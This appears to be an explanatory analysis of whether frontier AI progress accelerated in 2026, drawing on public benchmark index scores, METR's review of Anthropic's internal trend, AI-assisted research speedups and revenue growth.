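Six points is about five months of progress and far more than the usual scatter, so Fable 5.2 is the clearest candidate for a step change on the public index since reasoning models appeared. Its score is close to the top of the range that Epoch AI's fit gave for a record-setting model in late 2026, so it would be unusual but possible under the old trend.

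Revisions to the index could account for some of Fable 5.2's lead over Astra, because their scores of 174 and 167 may come from different editions. GPT-4's score, for example, is 122 in Globaia's chart but was 125.8 in an earlier edition from Epoch AI.

GPT-5 is a better starting point for measuring the pace because Epoch AI fixes its score at 150. The record rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra, or about 19 if measured to Fable 5.2 instead. The faster rate depends on that one model, and the next few releases could confirm it or bring it back down.

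It is also doubtful that a larger base caused this jump. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than Fable 5 did, and Business Today reports that it generates responses up to 30% faster than its predecessor. Better hardware could explain both changes even if the model is larger, but they give outsiders less reason to infer an increase in size than they had with Mythos Preview.

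Google was not far behind. Its Gemini 4 Carbon appears on seven of the benchmarks in Anthropic's table. It beat Fable 5.2 on business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%, and was within a point of it on reading charts, but was 8 to 10 points behind on operating a computer and on research tasks.

### Anthropic's internal trend

The best evidence of a lasting acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. METR was there from 12 August to 29 October, with access to training data, compute figures, staff and the scores of unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion, published on 5 November, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true factor could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

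METR based part of this on the Anthropic ECI (AECI), the company's own version of the index. The score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

These are almost the same slopes that Anthropic calculated in April, when the steeper one covered less than five months and depended heavily on Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview had been a single jump worth five months of progress, followed by progress at the old rate, the ratio would have fallen as new models arrived, to about 1.4 or 1.5 by October 2026, depending on how the line is fitted. A ratio of 1.9 after 12 months puts Anthropic about 11 months ahead of its old trend. One jump in April is therefore a poor explanation for the whole increase, although METR's interval barely allows it.

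Fable 5.1 provides a similar test. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a discussion of the model's system card, describes Fable 5.1's AECI score as "right on its Mythos-era trend". Between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.1, that trend would have added about 12 points, while the older, slower trend would have added about 6. Fable 5.1 therefore gained more than it would have if the earlier jump had been a one-time shift followed by a return to the old slope.

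In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that the released models alone are compatible with a single step at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a ratio of about 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. A model may be released months after its training ends, so the choice of date affects the comparison. If an analysis dated internal models by the end of training and others by their release, a two-month gap between those dates would add about 0.2 to a ratio measured over a year.

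### What caused the internal acceleration

METR, which had seen Anthropic's compute figures, was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This is important evidence that larger training runs do not explain the whole year's acceleration, but a larger base model could still have caused the April jump. A company can increase its compute at a steady rate and still move to a larger base all at once, when enough chips become available.

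METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other causes had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence, because staff had answered with little thought and individual productivity differs from the company's overall pace.

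The estimates had risen quickly. In July, Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5 system card that it did not observe a sustained doubling of its progress that it could attribute to AI. Two months later, Mowshowitz reports, the Opus 5.5 system card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. METR's figures imply a speedup of about 1.7 times from AI alone, still less than a doubling. But Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

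METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August and concluded that it "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's findings in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", and promised an analysis by Anthropic.

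Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because it was commercially sensitive and could help competitors move faster. METR also warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. It added that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

### Steady progress with spikes, or an acceleration

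The case for steady progress relies on the public index, where the highest score rose at close to its usual rate until September 2026. On this reading, the exceptional results were isolated. Mythos Preview was far ahead in exploit development, Astra was far ahead on ARC-AGI-3, and Fable 5.2's score may be another outlier or partly a result of changes to the index. Much of Anthropic's steeper internal trend would then reflect the company catching up with its competitors.

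METR's calculations offer some support for this. Globaia reports that the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when METR added other companies' models to the trend. If Anthropic had been behind in 2025, 1.4 times is a better measure of how much the frontier sped up. But if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, their old scores were too high, and 1.4 times understates the acceleration.

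Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman, writing in the publication Scheme, also argue that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a self-reinforcing acceleration does. According to Globaia's summary, they suggest that one bigger training run could have produced the jump, with an underlying lasting speedup of only 1.2 to 1.5 times. A larger base model matters most under this reading.

Those who see an acceleration argue that the public index shows it late. Outsiders can score only released models, and the leading companies now use stronger ones internally for months before releasing them. If this argument is right, Fable 5.2's score may be the first public sign of an improvement that METR had already seen in Anthropic's data.

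Revenue is a possible measure outside the benchmarks. Todd calculated in May that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But total growth can speed up even if no company's growth does. Suppose one of two companies has 80% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, only because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. Todd noted that this was happening as Anthropic grew faster than OpenAI.

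The two readings imply very different amounts of progress in 2027. Globaia reports that if Anthropic's current pace continues, the year would bring roughly two years of progress at the old rate. If each improvement in AI speeds up the research behind the next, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model projects four to five years' worth. A return to the old trend would be visible sooner, because after six months a company gaining 29 AECI points a year would be seven points ahead of one gaining 15. That gap is well beyond the usual scatter in Anthropic's scores.
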